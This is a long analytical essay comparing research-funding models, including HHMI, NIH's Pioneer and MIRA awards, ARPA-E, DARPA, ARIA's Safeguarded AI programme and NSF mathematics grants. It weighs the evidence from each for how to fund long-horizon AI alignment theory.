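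The detailed estimates run from 31% to 41%, depending on the weights. This excess is not visible in the raw counts, which average 3.48 flops for investigators and 3.45 for prize winners. It appears after adjustment partly because investigators' worst earlier papers ranked lower, at around the 34th percentile compared with the 40th for prize winners, which made them harder to fall below. (The table that gives these figures seems to have the labels for best and worst papers the wrong way round.)

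A bigger problem is that the investigators also published more papers overall, which gave them more chances to flop. Under the three sets of weights, they had 41%, 31% and 37% more flops and 52%, 26% and 25% more papers, respectively. Their flops per paper therefore differed by between −7% and +9%, which is close to no difference. This calculation is rough because the two models are not identical, but it makes the finding of 35% more flops weaker evidence of risk-taking. The flops still count against the idea that HHMI merely found scientists who were getting better at everything, since such scientists should have flopped less often per paper.

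### What the jury may have known

José Luis Ricón writes on his blog Nintil that more than 400 works had cited the study and that he could not find one that challenged it. His main objection is that the prize winners were weaker scientists from the start, and the paper's figures support this. Before appointment, the investigators averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1% and the prize winners averaged 3.7. Ricón doubts that any weighting can correct for this difference.

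Subtracting the earlier papers from the career totals leaves about 12.5 papers in the top 1% for investigators and about 4.2 for prize winners. Investigators had published 2.3 times as many of these papers as prize winners before HHMI funded them and published 3.0 times as many afterward, an increase of about 30%. Most of the difference between the groups at the end of the study therefore existed before the funding began.

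Ricón also points out that the facts available to the researchers explain little of HHMI's selection. The model that estimates each scientist's chance of appointment has a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. (He describes it as a Poisson regression that explains 16% of the variance, but it is a logit model, and pseudo-R² does not measure a share of variance.) If luck had decided the rest, the comparison would be close to a fair experiment. But the jury may have known something relevant that the researchers did not. After a first cut based mostly on records, it looked closely at each remaining nominee's credentials and plans, and an experienced biologist might well have been able to tell from these who was about to do important work.

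Ricón explains how this could produce the results by comparing the scientists to fund managers. Suppose some managers have equally good records, some through skill and others through luck, and a knowledgeable friend picks out the skilled ones. The two groups look the same on the day of selection and then diverge, although nobody has helped either of them. Ricón notes that the prize winners' rate of highly cited papers fell after the date of the appointments, as one would expect if more of them had been lucky.

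Azoulay and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out this kind of selection, but argue that it is unlikely because similar people, and sometimes the same people, sat on the prize juries, and because the two groups had worked on equally novel topics before the appointments. But the prize juries chose scientists at the very start of their independent careers, while HHMI's jury had several more years of work to assess. That extra evidence could have made HHMI's jury much better at identifying scientists who would later explore new topics, even if its members had no better judgment.

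They also considered whether adventurous scientists had sought out HHMI, but doubted it because candidates could not apply and depended on a small number of nominations from their universities. Ricón answers that universities knew what HHMI liked. Scientists now apply directly, so this defence would not work for a study of recent investigators.

Ricón trusts the plain estimate more, and gives it as 43% (the paper's coefficient works out at 44%). He says the researchers admit that their preferred method is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointments, but they argue that the plain estimate is. It assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without HHMI, and investigators had been unusually productive just before their appointments. The preferred method uses weights to find prize winners on a similar path. Neither estimate can correct for what only the jury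 knew, and the true effect could be smaller than both.

The results also depend heavily on the comparison group. An early version of the study, reported by MIT News, also compared the investigators with 92 scientists who held MERIT awards, which NIH gives to highly promising projects. The investigators published about twice as many top-5% papers as the prize winners and three times as many in the top 1%. Compared with the MERIT scientists, they published about the same number in the top 5% and 50% more in the top 1%. Azoulay told MIT News that the study was "the first word on the topic, not the last."

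### Money, prestige and students

Even if the appointments did cause the improvement, freedom may not be the reason. HHMI gave its investigators a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the programme makes scientists more productive or just pays for more output. They argue that papers per dollar is a poor measure if really creative ideas are scarce at any level of funding, and that the changes in research topics do not depend on how much the scientists published.

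Prestige could also matter, because scientists may cite a paper more when its author has a famous appointment. Azoulay and two other colleagues tested this separately with papers that investigators had written before HHMI chose them. The appointment could not have improved those papers, and it raised their citations only modestly, so prestige is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

The effect of students is harder to dismiss. The 73 investigators trained 83 scientists who later won early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained 90. Azoulay and colleagues think that talented young researchers who liked exploratory work probably sought out HHMI laboratories. If so, some of the extra papers in the top 1% came from better students, and a theorist working alone on a long grant would not have that help.

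### The Pioneer Award and its cost

NIH started its own person-based grant, the Director's Pioneer Award, in 2004. *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) covers the 35 scientists who won the award in 2004–2006. They received five years of funding without having to propose a detailed project. The evaluation compares them with matched R01 holders, HHMI investigators and finalists who missed the award. It also compares the Pioneer grants with random sets of R01 grants that together cost the same.

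According to Ricón, as well as using citations, the evaluators had 94 experts rate the impact and innovation of 1,923 papers, up to five for each researcher. The experts rated the Pioneers' work well above that of the matched R01 holders, whose upper quartile was about level with the Pioneers' lower quartile. HHMI investigators scored as well as or better than Pioneers on every measure. That could mean that longer and larger support is better, or that HHMI is better at picking people.

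The finalists may be the best comparison group in this literature, because the same committee also thought highly of them. Pioneers outperformed them, but the finalists had slightly fewer citations before the award, so the committee was not choosing at random among equally strong candidates. An earlier report on the programme also found that 80% of unsuccessful applicants pursued at least part of their proposed research, and 24% pursued all of it, with other grants or with no funding.

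The award compares less favourably per dollar. An average R01 cost almost half as much as a Pioneer grant, and Ricón finds that the random sets of R01s produced about twice as many papers for the same money. Most of these sets also had more citations in total. According to the official summary, the Pioneers matched or outperformed the random sets on bibliometric measures of impact. This probably refers to measures per paper.

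Advocates of the award can answer that a few outstanding results matter more than total citations. At the 90th percentile, the Pioneers' papers did have more citations than those in the random sets. But the random sets contained about twice as many papers, so they could have had as many outstanding ones even if their typical quality was lower. A funder of speculative theory would want to know the number of exceptional results per dollar, but Ricón notes that the evaluation does not report upper-end results per dollar.

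### Flexible grants on a larger scale

HHMI and the Pioneer Award serve a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for ordinary grantees, and that HHMI's detailed feedback takes much of eminent reviewers' time and might get worse if the programme grew. A newer NIH scheme partly tests these concerns. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which supports much of NIH's basic biology, offers a five-year grant called MIRA for a laboratory's whole programme of research. NIGMS's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)* gives the grant's purpose as stability and flexibility. A scientist who accepts a MIRA gives up other NIGMS grants. MIRA is no longer limited to a few scientists. In its current call for applications, NIGMS describes it as making up over 60% of its R01-type grants.

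Scientists who apply to renew a MIRA succeed much more often than those who apply to renew an R01. NIGMS (2022) reported success rates of 86.0% for MIRA holders and 45.3% for R01 holders. According to FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, the rates were 94% for MIRAs and 48% for R01s among established scientists, and 72% and 33% among those who had won their first grant early in their careers.

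There is little evidence on what MIRA holders do with this security. *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* (Robinson-Hamm, 2022) describes an early NIGMS analysis that compared them with matched R01 holders. Established scientists with a MIRA published more papers a year than their R01 counterparts, as did early-career scientists from the first MIRA cohorts. Early-career scientists from more recent cohorts published at the same rate as their counterparts, though they had had less time to publish. MIRA holders also applied for fewer grants elsewhere in NIH, which suggests that they spent less time writing applications.

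These results make it less likely that flexible grants are harmful outside an elite. But NIGMS was assessing its own programme, and a matched comparison of MIRA and R01 holders has the same weakness as the HHMI study, because reviewers may have chosen better scientists in ways the matching missed. The analysis also counted papers and citations and did not test whether anyone had moved to riskier questions, although encouraging such moves is the main reason to offer flexible grants for speculative work.

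### Recognised successes and citations in alignment theory

HHMI waits until a candidate has already succeeded at something. In the 1990s, its jury looked for an influential paper that did not have the candidate's former supervisor among its authors. The prize winners show what happens when a funder chooses earlier. Expert juries had picked out all 393 as exceptional, yet 45 of them did so little of note afterwards that the study could not use them. About 4% had joined the National Academy of Sciences by the end of the study, compared with a third of the HHMI investigators. (That comparison may flatter HHMI, because existing members elect new ones and many are HHMI investigators themselves.)

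Few people in alignment theory have a comparable record, and a good record is harder to interpret. The proof in "Logical Induction" shows mathematical ability, but not whether its authors are good at choosing problems that matter for real AI systems. Eminent mathematicians who enter the field from elsewhere would satisfy HHMI's jury as mathematicians, but they have no record of choosing alignment problems. A strong record should make a funder more confident that the person will find results, but only a little more confident that the results will be relevant.

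HHMI's programme for newer faculty, the Freeman Hrabowski Scholars, is a closer precedent for a funder who has to choose scientists early in their careers. It accepts people with at most seven years of experience and offers them five years of support, renewable once. However, the 2011 study did not cover this programme, and the evidence about investigators with established records may not apply to it.

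Citations are also a better guide in biology than in alignment theory. Thousands of biology laboratories work on related problems, and a method such as Capecchi's attracts citations because other people use it and find that it works. Even in biology, the Pioneer evaluators also asked 94 experts for their opinions. A paper on idealised agents is mostly cited by people who already accept its premises. If an alignment funder repeated the HHMI study and found that its grantees produced 97% more highly cited papers, it would know only that they had become more influential among theorists.

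Some of HHMI's practices could still be useful where citations can't be used to judge the work. A funder could ask a theorist for their five best results after several years, have outsiders question them in person, and promise two years of salary if it decides not to renew the grant. Outside mathematicians could judge how deep the results were, though probably not how relevant they were to alignment. This should also cost far less than HHMI's grants, because a theorist needs a salary and perhaps a few colleagues rather than a laboratory. HHMI's unimpressive output per dollar is therefore a weaker objection to long grants for theory than to long grants for biology.

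Alignment theorists may also have a different alternative to a long grant. The prize winners in the HHMI study stayed in science and lived on project grants, and so few people left science altogether that Azoulay and colleagues could not use leaving as a measure of failure. An alignment theorist who loses funding may well stop doing theory and take a job at an AI company. A long appointment might matter mainly because it keeps that person in the field. The HHMI study does not measure this benefit, because both groups of scientists it compared had careers in research.

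## Records of ARPA-style agencies, including one that funds safety mathematics

HHMI lets a scientist choose the problem and judges the results years later. At an ARPA-style agency, an official chooses the problem, picks the teams and can stop their work part-way. Most of the research on this arrangement concerns DARPA and ARPA-E, an agency for energy technology that has operated since 2009. According to the National Academies, the law that created ARPA-E made it look much like DARPA. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, describe how both agencies work. All four authors had helped with a National Academies review of ARPA-E, so they know the agency well but are not complete outsiders. (Pierre Azoulay was also the first author of the HHMI study.)

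### Four elements of the ARPA model

The first element is a flexible organisation. DARPA and ARPA-E report almost directly to the heads of their departments, hire outside the usual civil service rules and can write unusual contracts. A DARPA manager can get millions of dollars to a researcher almost overnight. Programme directors come from universities, companies or other parts of government and serve one short term, so they have no long career at the agency to protect.

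Directors also design their own programmes. A new director at ARPA-E spends up to 18 months talking to researchers and companies, looking for a neglected problem that a targeted sum could help to solve. The director then pitches a programme to the agency's leaders, who might approve $30 million for ten teams. Programmes often have numerical targets. A 2010 programme on storing electricity was open only to ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, which would have transformed the industry. Companies later used that figure as their own benchmark.

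The third element is discretion in choosing projects. DARPA managers can select them without outside reviewers, while ARPA-E's directors collect reviews but do not have to follow them. Directors also help put teams together. Robert Taylor was the manager behind the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. He gave the contract to a team that included the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, which he thought was a better cultural fit than Raytheon.

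Finally, directors manage the projects actively. Teams report every quarter, and directors can change a project's milestones, budget and timetable. They can also end a project that fails to progress, and Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* says this can happen quickly.

### Exploration by the director

On Manso's account, researchers who can lose their funding by missing a milestone can be expected to avoid risky approaches. Azoulay and colleagues accept that tight control might hinder exploration by researchers, but argue that in the ARPA model the director does most of the exploring. The director chooses an undeveloped area, backs several competing approaches to it and drops those that do badly. Exploration therefore depends on the director being able to tolerate failures, even if the individual teams cannot.

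If a director funds ten independent projects that each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The director can count the programme as a success even if the other nine teams fail.

The teams still have a reason to avoid risk. A director can counter this by picking bold proposals at the start, and by knowing the subject well enough to notice when a team has swapped a hard problem for an easier one. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the quality of the agency's work therefore depends heavily on the talent of a few people.

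Short terms free directors to take risks, but they also make it difficult to hold directors to account. If a director on a three-year term spends 18 months designing a programme and its projects then run for three years, the director leaves when the projects are half finished, before anyone knows whether the risks paid off. The outcome may have little effect on the director's next job, except through their reputation among researchers in the field.

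Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the four elements work best together. For example, a funder that lets one person pick unusual projects might do worse than a conventional one if nobody then manages those projects closely. They did not test this, but it is relevant to alignment funders that have adopted only part of the model. Manifund's regrantors have a director's discretion over small grants, but a small grant gives them little power to manage the work afterwards.

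DARPA has not always followed the ARPA model. In the 1960s and 1990s it issued broad calls and funded people it thought were good. Under George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether from 2001, it relied more on milestones and on reviews that could end a project. During Tether's tenure, the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half, although its total funding stayed the same. The ARPANET, the model's best-known success, dates from the looser period of the 1960s, when DARPA was closer to HHMI than the four elements suggest. It is therefore weak evidence for managing theorists by milestones.

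### How ARPA-E's directors chose projects

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses ARPA-E's internal records to examine 1,216 full proposals from 2009–2015, of which the agency selected 31%. About three outside experts scored each proposal. The directors saw these scores but could ignore them, so the researchers could work out which proposals a conventional ranking would have funded.

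Goldstein and Kearney ranked each programme's proposals by mean reviewer score and drew a line below as many as the director had chosen, so if the director had chosen nine, the line fell below the top nine. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, which had cost $393 million in total, 55% had been below the line. Choosing without regard to scores would have put about 69% below it. The directors therefore paid some attention to the reviewers, or happened to agree with them, but departed from the ranking in about half of their choices.

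Each extra point in a proposal's mean score, on a five-point scale, raised its chance of selection by about 19 percentage points. If directors had selected the proposals with the highest mean scores, the increase would have been about 47 percentage points.

ARPA-E's directors seem to have given more weight to a proposal's highest review score than to its lowest. Among proposals with the same lowest score, an extra point in the highest score raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points. The lowest score made no measurable difference once the highest was known. The directors tended to prefer a proposal scored 5 and 1 to one scored 3 and 3, which a panel that averages scores would rate equally. It is less certain that they favored disagreement among reviewers for its own sake. When Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, that preference lost statistical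 significance, while the preference for a high top score became stronger.

Proposals that reviewers called "creative" were also selected more often than others with the same mean score. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers tested fifteen words and only "creative" predicted selection once they controlled for mean score.

A rule favoring proposals with one strong supporter could help unusual theory overcome the novelty penalty in peer review. It would especially suit alignment theory, where a reviewer may reject a proposal because they reject the whole approach. But in a small field it is easy to find one enthusiastic reviewer for almost anything, so the director still has to judge whether that reviewer is right. Goldstein and Kearney cannot tell how ARPA-E's directors made that judgment. Some of the directors they interviewed ignored the scores and read the comments. Some wanted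 a mixture of safe and risky projects, while others wanted mostly risky ones.

### What happened to the projects

Goldstein and Kearney also compared the early results of projects above and below the line, allowing for the programme, the type of organisation and the size of the award. The intervals in this table are calculated from their standard errors.

| Early result | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for projects below the line, in percentage points | Approximate 95% interval |
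|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement, such as private investment or a new company | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |

They conclude that the directors' choices did not significantly reduce short-term performance. That is a fair reading, but the intervals are wide enough to include a substantial loss or gain. In one of the other comparisons, projects that would have fallen below a cutoff based on their lowest score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The researchers ran fifteen such comparisons, so one result like this could easily be chance.

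A larger problem is that nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have turned out. The directors may have seen promise that reviewers missed in low-scoring proposals. Or review scores may be poor predictors of early results, in which case almost any way of choosing would have done as well. Goldstein and Kearney's data fit both explanations, so they do not show that a director chooses better than a panel.

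Papers and patents are also far removed from ARPA-E's purpose. Azoulay and colleagues point out that politicians must decide a funder's future before anyone can measure how often it finds one-in-a-thousand ideas. If one project in a thousand transformed an industry, an agency that had finished 165 projects would still have an 85% chance of no such success. In 2018 they wrote that ARPA-E had no success comparable to the internet or GPS, but its record was then too short for this to count heavily against it.

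Later comparisons favor ARPA-E on intermediate measures. Goldstein and Kearney cite research in which its projects did well on patents and publications compared with projects funded by other parts of the Department of Energy. They also cite a 2020 study in *Nature Energy* that found start-ups with ARPA-E money were more innovative than other clean-technology start-ups, though those with ARPA-E money might still have trouble attracting investment. According to Physics Today, an ARPA-E spokesperson objected that this study left out start-ups that grew out of university research. These comparisons share a weakness with the HHMI study, since a good director may have picked teams that would have done well anyway. Kearney also invests for a firm that backs some companies with ARPA-E funding, so the researchers are not entirely disinterested.

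The records also show that directors were far more likely to end a project early if it had missed major milestones, and were likely to give more money to projects with good ratings. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) treats this as risk management, because an agency that can stop a bad project loses less by starting it.

ARPA-E extended projects more often than it cut them. Among the 165 finished projects, the average length grew from the planned 2.2 years to 2.7, and the average award grew from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. ARPA-E's directors adjusted projects as they went, rather than starting many and abandoning most of them. The ARPA model therefore looks less threatening to researchers than its reputation suggests, although the possibility of termination could still discourage risky work even if it seldom happened.

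We cannot tell from the records whether the directors stopped the right projects, because nobody knows what those projects would have produced. A missed milestone is probably good evidence of trouble in a battery project, but a theorist who misses one may have discovered that it was the wrong milestone, which is sometimes their most useful finding of the year.

### DARPA's successes and the Strategic Computing Initiative

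DARPA's reputation rests largely on successes such as the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft. People talk about these projects because they worked, so the stories don't show how often DARPA programmes fail. A funder who read only about the successes would overestimate how well the model works, even if every story were accurate.

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative is a useful counterexample. It pursued machine intelligence from 1983 to 1993 and ended without achieving it. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman wrote an account of the program from inside the agency. According to Azoulay and colleagues, they are the only academic researchers known to have had access to DARPA's archives.

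Roland and Shiman describe programme managers who connected researchers, and an agency that took neglected military ideas as far as a proof of concept. Azoulay and colleagues use the same features to explain what makes DARPA distinctive. The initiative had these features and still missed its main aim, so they are not enough to make a programme succeed.

One failure or one success is not enough to estimate a failure rate. That would require records of ordinary DARPA programmes, including forgotten ones. The closest substitute is ARPA-E's data, which cover the whole range of projects but only a few years of results.

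### Conditions for using the model

Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for using the ARPA model. The most demanding is that the funder must have a clear mission with measurable goals and sub-goals, because a director cannot actively manage a project without some way to tell whether it is on track. They think the BRAIN Initiative, an NIH effort to revolutionise the understanding of the human brain, may not suit an ARPA-style agency because nobody can measure how much of the brain scientists understand, even though the mission sounds clear. They also say the model is not appropriate for basic research done without practical ends in mind.

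The second condition concerns how far a technology has developed. Performance often follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy gains run out. Azoulay and colleagues think the model works best near the start of the curve, when the technology exists but few people have worked on it. They also require a market obstacle that keeps good ideas from reaching users unaided. In energy, for instance, new technologies need a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers from the start.

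Alignment theory probably meets the last of these conditions. A company has limited reason to pay for theory that would help its competitors equally, and there is no established way to turn a theorem into a change in how developers train models. Whether alignment theory meets the other two conditions is harder to judge and depends on the kind of theory.

Agent foundations has a practical purpose, so it is not basic research in the strict sense, but it lacks sub-goals that would measure progress in understanding agency. A director could ask for a proof of a named theorem by a given date, but would first have to know which theorem mattered. Much of the achievement in logical induction was finding a good criterion for reasoning under logical uncertainty, so a director could not have written that criterion into the programme beforehand. Agent foundations may also come before the start of any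 S-curve, since there is not yet a technology to improve.

ARC's work is a better fit. ARC wants methods that predict a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does, and a director could turn this goal into a series of targets. The first might cover small networks with random parameters, and later ones might cover larger, trained networks using a fixed amount of computation. Missing such a target would be informative. But the targets would mostly measure whether the researchers were finding the methods they were looking for. They would be a weaker test of whether those methods could catch a deceptive model, which is the reason for wanting them.

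Formal verification fits best, and DARPA has already run a programme on it called HACMS. The programme used seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. Researchers had published a machine-checked proof of seL4's correctness in 2009. According to ARIA, components like seL4 withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a piloted helicopter. The programme had a clear specification and a practical test, which was whether skilled attackers could get in.

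HACMS shows that an ARPA-style agency can get useful results from mathematics. However, its success with seL4 came from applying an existing proof technique, and the effort such proofs require has tended to rise steeply with the size of the system. HACMS is therefore a precedent for the late stage of alignment theory, when a result exists and needs to be tested in practice. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive, which may help explain why ARIA refers to it so often.

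### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme comes closest to a direct test of the ARPA model on alignment theory. David Dalrymple, its first programme director, published its founding thesis in early 2024. He wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check whether another AI's actions stayed within agreed limits. The gatekeeper would need a mathematical model of that AI's environment, a precise statement of what counted as harm, and a proof that the chance of harm was below some bound.

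The plan had three parts. Theorists and software developers would create a language for such models and a system for checking the proofs. A single institution would receive £18 million to adapt the most advanced AI systems to write the models and find the proofs. Other teams would then try the whole method on practical problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

Dalrymple also hoped to change what governments and companies thought was possible. In a simple game-theoretic model, he estimated that people expected this route to safe AI to take about 30 years of research, too long for rivals to agree to wait. He thought a successful programme could cut the expected time to about 13 years, which might make agreement rational. The plan therefore assumed that cooperation could still matter for more than a decade.

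ARIA lists 22 projects in the theory strand, mostly at universities but including two independent researchers. Their shared task was to produce a single, roughly dissertation-length definition of the languages the rest of the programme would use. One project belongs to Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic work is part of agent foundations.

Kosoy's inclusion shows what a well-informed director can add. In a list of early questions for the theorists, ARIA pointed out that computer scientists and AI safety researchers had independently found much the same structure for combining probability with deeper kinds of uncertainty, and asked whether someone could unify the two versions. A conventional panel might have sent these proposals to different reviewers and missed the connection.

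Dalrymple managed the theorists more loosely than ARPA-E manages its battery projects. Each team would start with one or two projects, but he expected that it might make sense to change problems every quarter, or even every month. He planned to judge the teams partly by how much they built on each other's work and partly by subjective review. The theorists therefore had much of the freedom that HHMI gives its investigators, within an area he had chosen.

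This was a sensible response to the lack of measurable sub-goals, but a group of 22 teams can make heavy use of each other's results without any of the results being useful to outsiders. The teams working on practical problems had to check whether they were. After feedback on the first version of the thesis, ARIA brought their work forward so that theorists would learn early what users needed. If those teams later changed direction, the theorists would lose some of their guidance about what was relevant.

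### The changes of 2025 and 2026

By November 2025, ARIA had supported a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million. Applications were about to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recounts telling Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the teams. The technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop immediately. Dalrymple says he had not realised this was possible. The three of them called the chief executive, who agreed.

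He thought ordinary AI progress would supply much of what the £18 million was meant to buy because each of the latest four or five leading models had been more capable than he had expected for its release date. Outside measurements were consistent with this.

The rest of the plan changed over the following months. ARIA dropped a second round of funding for applications in physical systems such as power grids, but let existing projects run to their scheduled end. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as programme director. She published a new thesis in May 2026.

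| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Plan in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and tools | Languages and proof-checking for the gatekeeper | A broader open-source toolkit for AI agents, with the £18 million added |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one institution | Cancelled |
| Applications | Physical systems such as power grids | Cybersecurity first, with other areas later |
| Hoped-for wider effect | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Software and infrastructure that are harder to attack |

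The £18 million was about 30% of the programme's £59 million. Few funders could move so large a share of a budget after one conversation and a phone call, and a peer-reviewed scheme would probably have had to finish the competition first. Azoulay and colleagues describe this flexibility. The decision hurt the teams that had spent months on proposals that ARIA never judged. If funders did this often, good teams might stop applying.

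The theorists were much less exposed. ARIA said the contracts, funding and objectives of the teams working on theory and tools would not change. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began, so the handover did not leave their work to a stranger with different interests, which is one of the risks of short terms for directors. An alignment funder that wants to stay free to change plans could likewise promise theorists stable contracts and keep its flexibility for later stages of the programme.

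The £18 million went to a part of the programme that covers databases, ways for people to check the work of AI agents, and research on how institutions should govern the results, as well as mathematics. Faster AI progress made these tools more valuable, because AI agents that can write proofs need a language to write them in and a system to check them. Alignment theory without such a link to what AI agents can do might have fared worse in the same review.

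The programme's purpose has also changed. Dalrymple first planned to develop a general method of keeping advanced AI within safe limits. The new plan is more about making software and infrastructure secure in a world with advanced AI. ARIA cites the speed of AI progress and the reduced likelihood of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. Dalrymple also wanted faster feedback, and thought that information technology offered it. Cybersecurity is also the area where an ARPA-style director can most easily set measurable goals. DARPA moved in a similar direction under pressure to show results, first in the 1970s and again after 2001. These cases suggest that the ARPA model tends to steer theory towards problems with a clear test, which may not be the problems that matter most for alignment.

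It is still unclear whether cancelling the machine-learning work was right. Ammann's thesis cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data, a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This supports Dalrymple's forecast about coding, but it is weaker evidence that commercial models will learn to describe a power grid accurately, or to train a controller together with a proof that it is safe. The £18 million would also have paid for that work. ARIA is still asking how far AI agents can improve formal verification, and whether it should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

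Nobody ran the original plan alongside the new one, and nearly all the evidence about the change comes from the people who made it. ARIA has been criticised for how it used its discretion elsewhere. *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* (Amin and Wichers) reported that some recipients had set up British companies only days or weeks before their awards. ARIA replied that more than 80% of its funding goes to teams in the UK. The article is not about Safeguarded AI, but it shows why an agency with few formal checks needs outside scrutiny, even of decisions that look sensible.

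The programme is due to end in late 2027. By then, it should be clear whether the software developers have used the theorists' definitions and whether anyone outside the programme has adopted the toolkit. The theory's larger aims will take longer to judge. Ammann compares the most ambitious version with the relational model of data that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, on which the database industry later grew. ARIA expects the most important applications to come from others after the programme ends.

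A successful demonstration may not show whether the theory was valuable either. In late 2025, Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness, for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. HACMS had already shown that verified software could resist attack without any of the new mathematics. If AI agents make the older methods cheaper, ARIA could end up with an excellent firewall that uses little from the 22 theory projects. A better test would be a system that the older methods could not describe, such as a power grid controlled by a neural network in unpredictable weather. ARIA cancelled its second round of funding for that kind of application in favour of cybersecurity.

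## Mathematics funding and the evidence on long delays

ARIA turned towards cybersecurity partly because its programme director wanted faster feedback. Mathematicians with NSF grants face much less pressure for fast feedback. NSF's *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs* (2026), the call that now covers most of the agency's mathematics funding, does not require applicants to promise a near-term product or commercial outcome. NSF mathematics is therefore an obvious precedent for funding theory with no known date of use. Defenders of such funding often cite theorems that became useful decades or centuries later. These examples are real, but they are weak evidence of how often theory becomes useful or how much a funder can speed it up.

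### Small grants on top of a university salary

NSF is the largest federal funder of fundamental mathematics on American campuses, according to the American Mathematical Society. It expects to make 400 to 600 awards under the new call from a budget of $200 million, an average of about $333,000 to $500,000 each. Applicants with ambitious projects can request up to five years of funding. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution was up to $160 million.

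The grants can be small because universities pay most of the salaries. Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, says the usual mathematics grant covers a month of summer salary, a graduate student and some travel. A mathematician who loses the grant normally keeps their job, unlike a theorist living on philanthropic grants.

In most cases, three or more outside experts review a proposal for its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", NSF's term for benefits to society. NSF also counts publications and the training of students as measures of success, so the benefits don't have to come from the theorems. NSF's *Funding rates* gives a success rate of 27% in fiscal 2024 for the directorate that includes mathematics. Within that directorate, the rate was 18% in astronomy and 33% in chemistry.

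NSF also pays for workshops and for research institutes, where mathematicians from different universities spend time on a shared topic. In August 2025 it announced more than $74 million for six of these institutes. Workshops that need $200,000 or less can go ahead without outside review. Alignment funders could easily copy the workshops, which are cheap and give outsiders a chance to look at the theory.

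The existing system could fund some alignment theory. NSF's Foundations programme supports mathematical logic and its applications to AI and formal verification, so a logician at a university could propose work similar to logical induction. Reviewers would judge the proposal mainly as logic. A theorist with no institution could not apply, because NSF accepts proposals only from organisations.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

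The mathematics division's budget grew from $219 million in fiscal 2013 to $248 million in fiscal 2023, according to the American Statistical Association's *FY25 NIH, NSF, and AHRQ Budget Developments* (2024). The budget rose by 13% while consumer prices rose by about 30%. The Trump administration then proposed $56.8 million for fiscal 2026 (Pierson, 2025, *FY26 NIH, NSF, and AHRQ Budget Developments*), 77% below the 2023 level. NSF's request implied that the agency-wide success rate for research grants would fall from 24% to 6%, according to AERA's *FY 2026 Budget Request Includes Deep Cuts for Federal Research Agencies*.

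Congress rejected most of the cut and gave NSF $8.75 billion, compared with the $3.9 billion requested. But with less than a month of the fiscal year left, the number of new grants in the mathematical sciences was more than 30% below its 2021–2024 average (Zhang 2026, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*).

Two changes in how NSF handles its money help explain the fall across the agency. According to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Nature*, NSF moved $1 billion into a central account that its core programmes could not use. It also began paying most new grants in full at the start instead of in yearly instalments.

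The second change reduces the number of new grants even if total spending stays the same. Suppose a programme has $100 million a year and makes four-year grants of $400,000. If it pays in yearly instalments, it can start 250 grants each year. In the year it switches to paying in full, it still owes $75 million on older grants, so it can afford only about 60 new ones. Once it has paid off the older grants, it can start 250 a year again, so part of the fall may be temporary.

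Paying in full at the start also gives researchers some of the long commitment required in Manso's model. But FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding* notes that NSF has tried to cancel funding it had already awarded. The $200 million for mathematics also depends on future decisions by Congress. So even a government agency that has existed for decades may be an unreliable source of money for a twenty-year problem.

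### Following citations from patents to papers

Stories about useful theorems cannot show how long theory usually takes to find a use, so researchers have looked for a measure that covers science as a whole. In a 2017 paper in *Science*, the economists Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones followed citations between nearly 5 million US patents and 32 million scientific papers. As Madhusoodanan (2017) explains in *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office*, a paper has a distance of 1 if a patent cites it directly, a distance of 2 if a patent cites another paper that cites it, and so on.

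Among papers with at least one citation, 80% were connected to a later patent by some chain of citations. Patents that cited a paper directly were filed an average of about six years after the paper was published. Indirect links typically appeared within 20 years. Jones concluded that discoveries bring practical benefits "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future."

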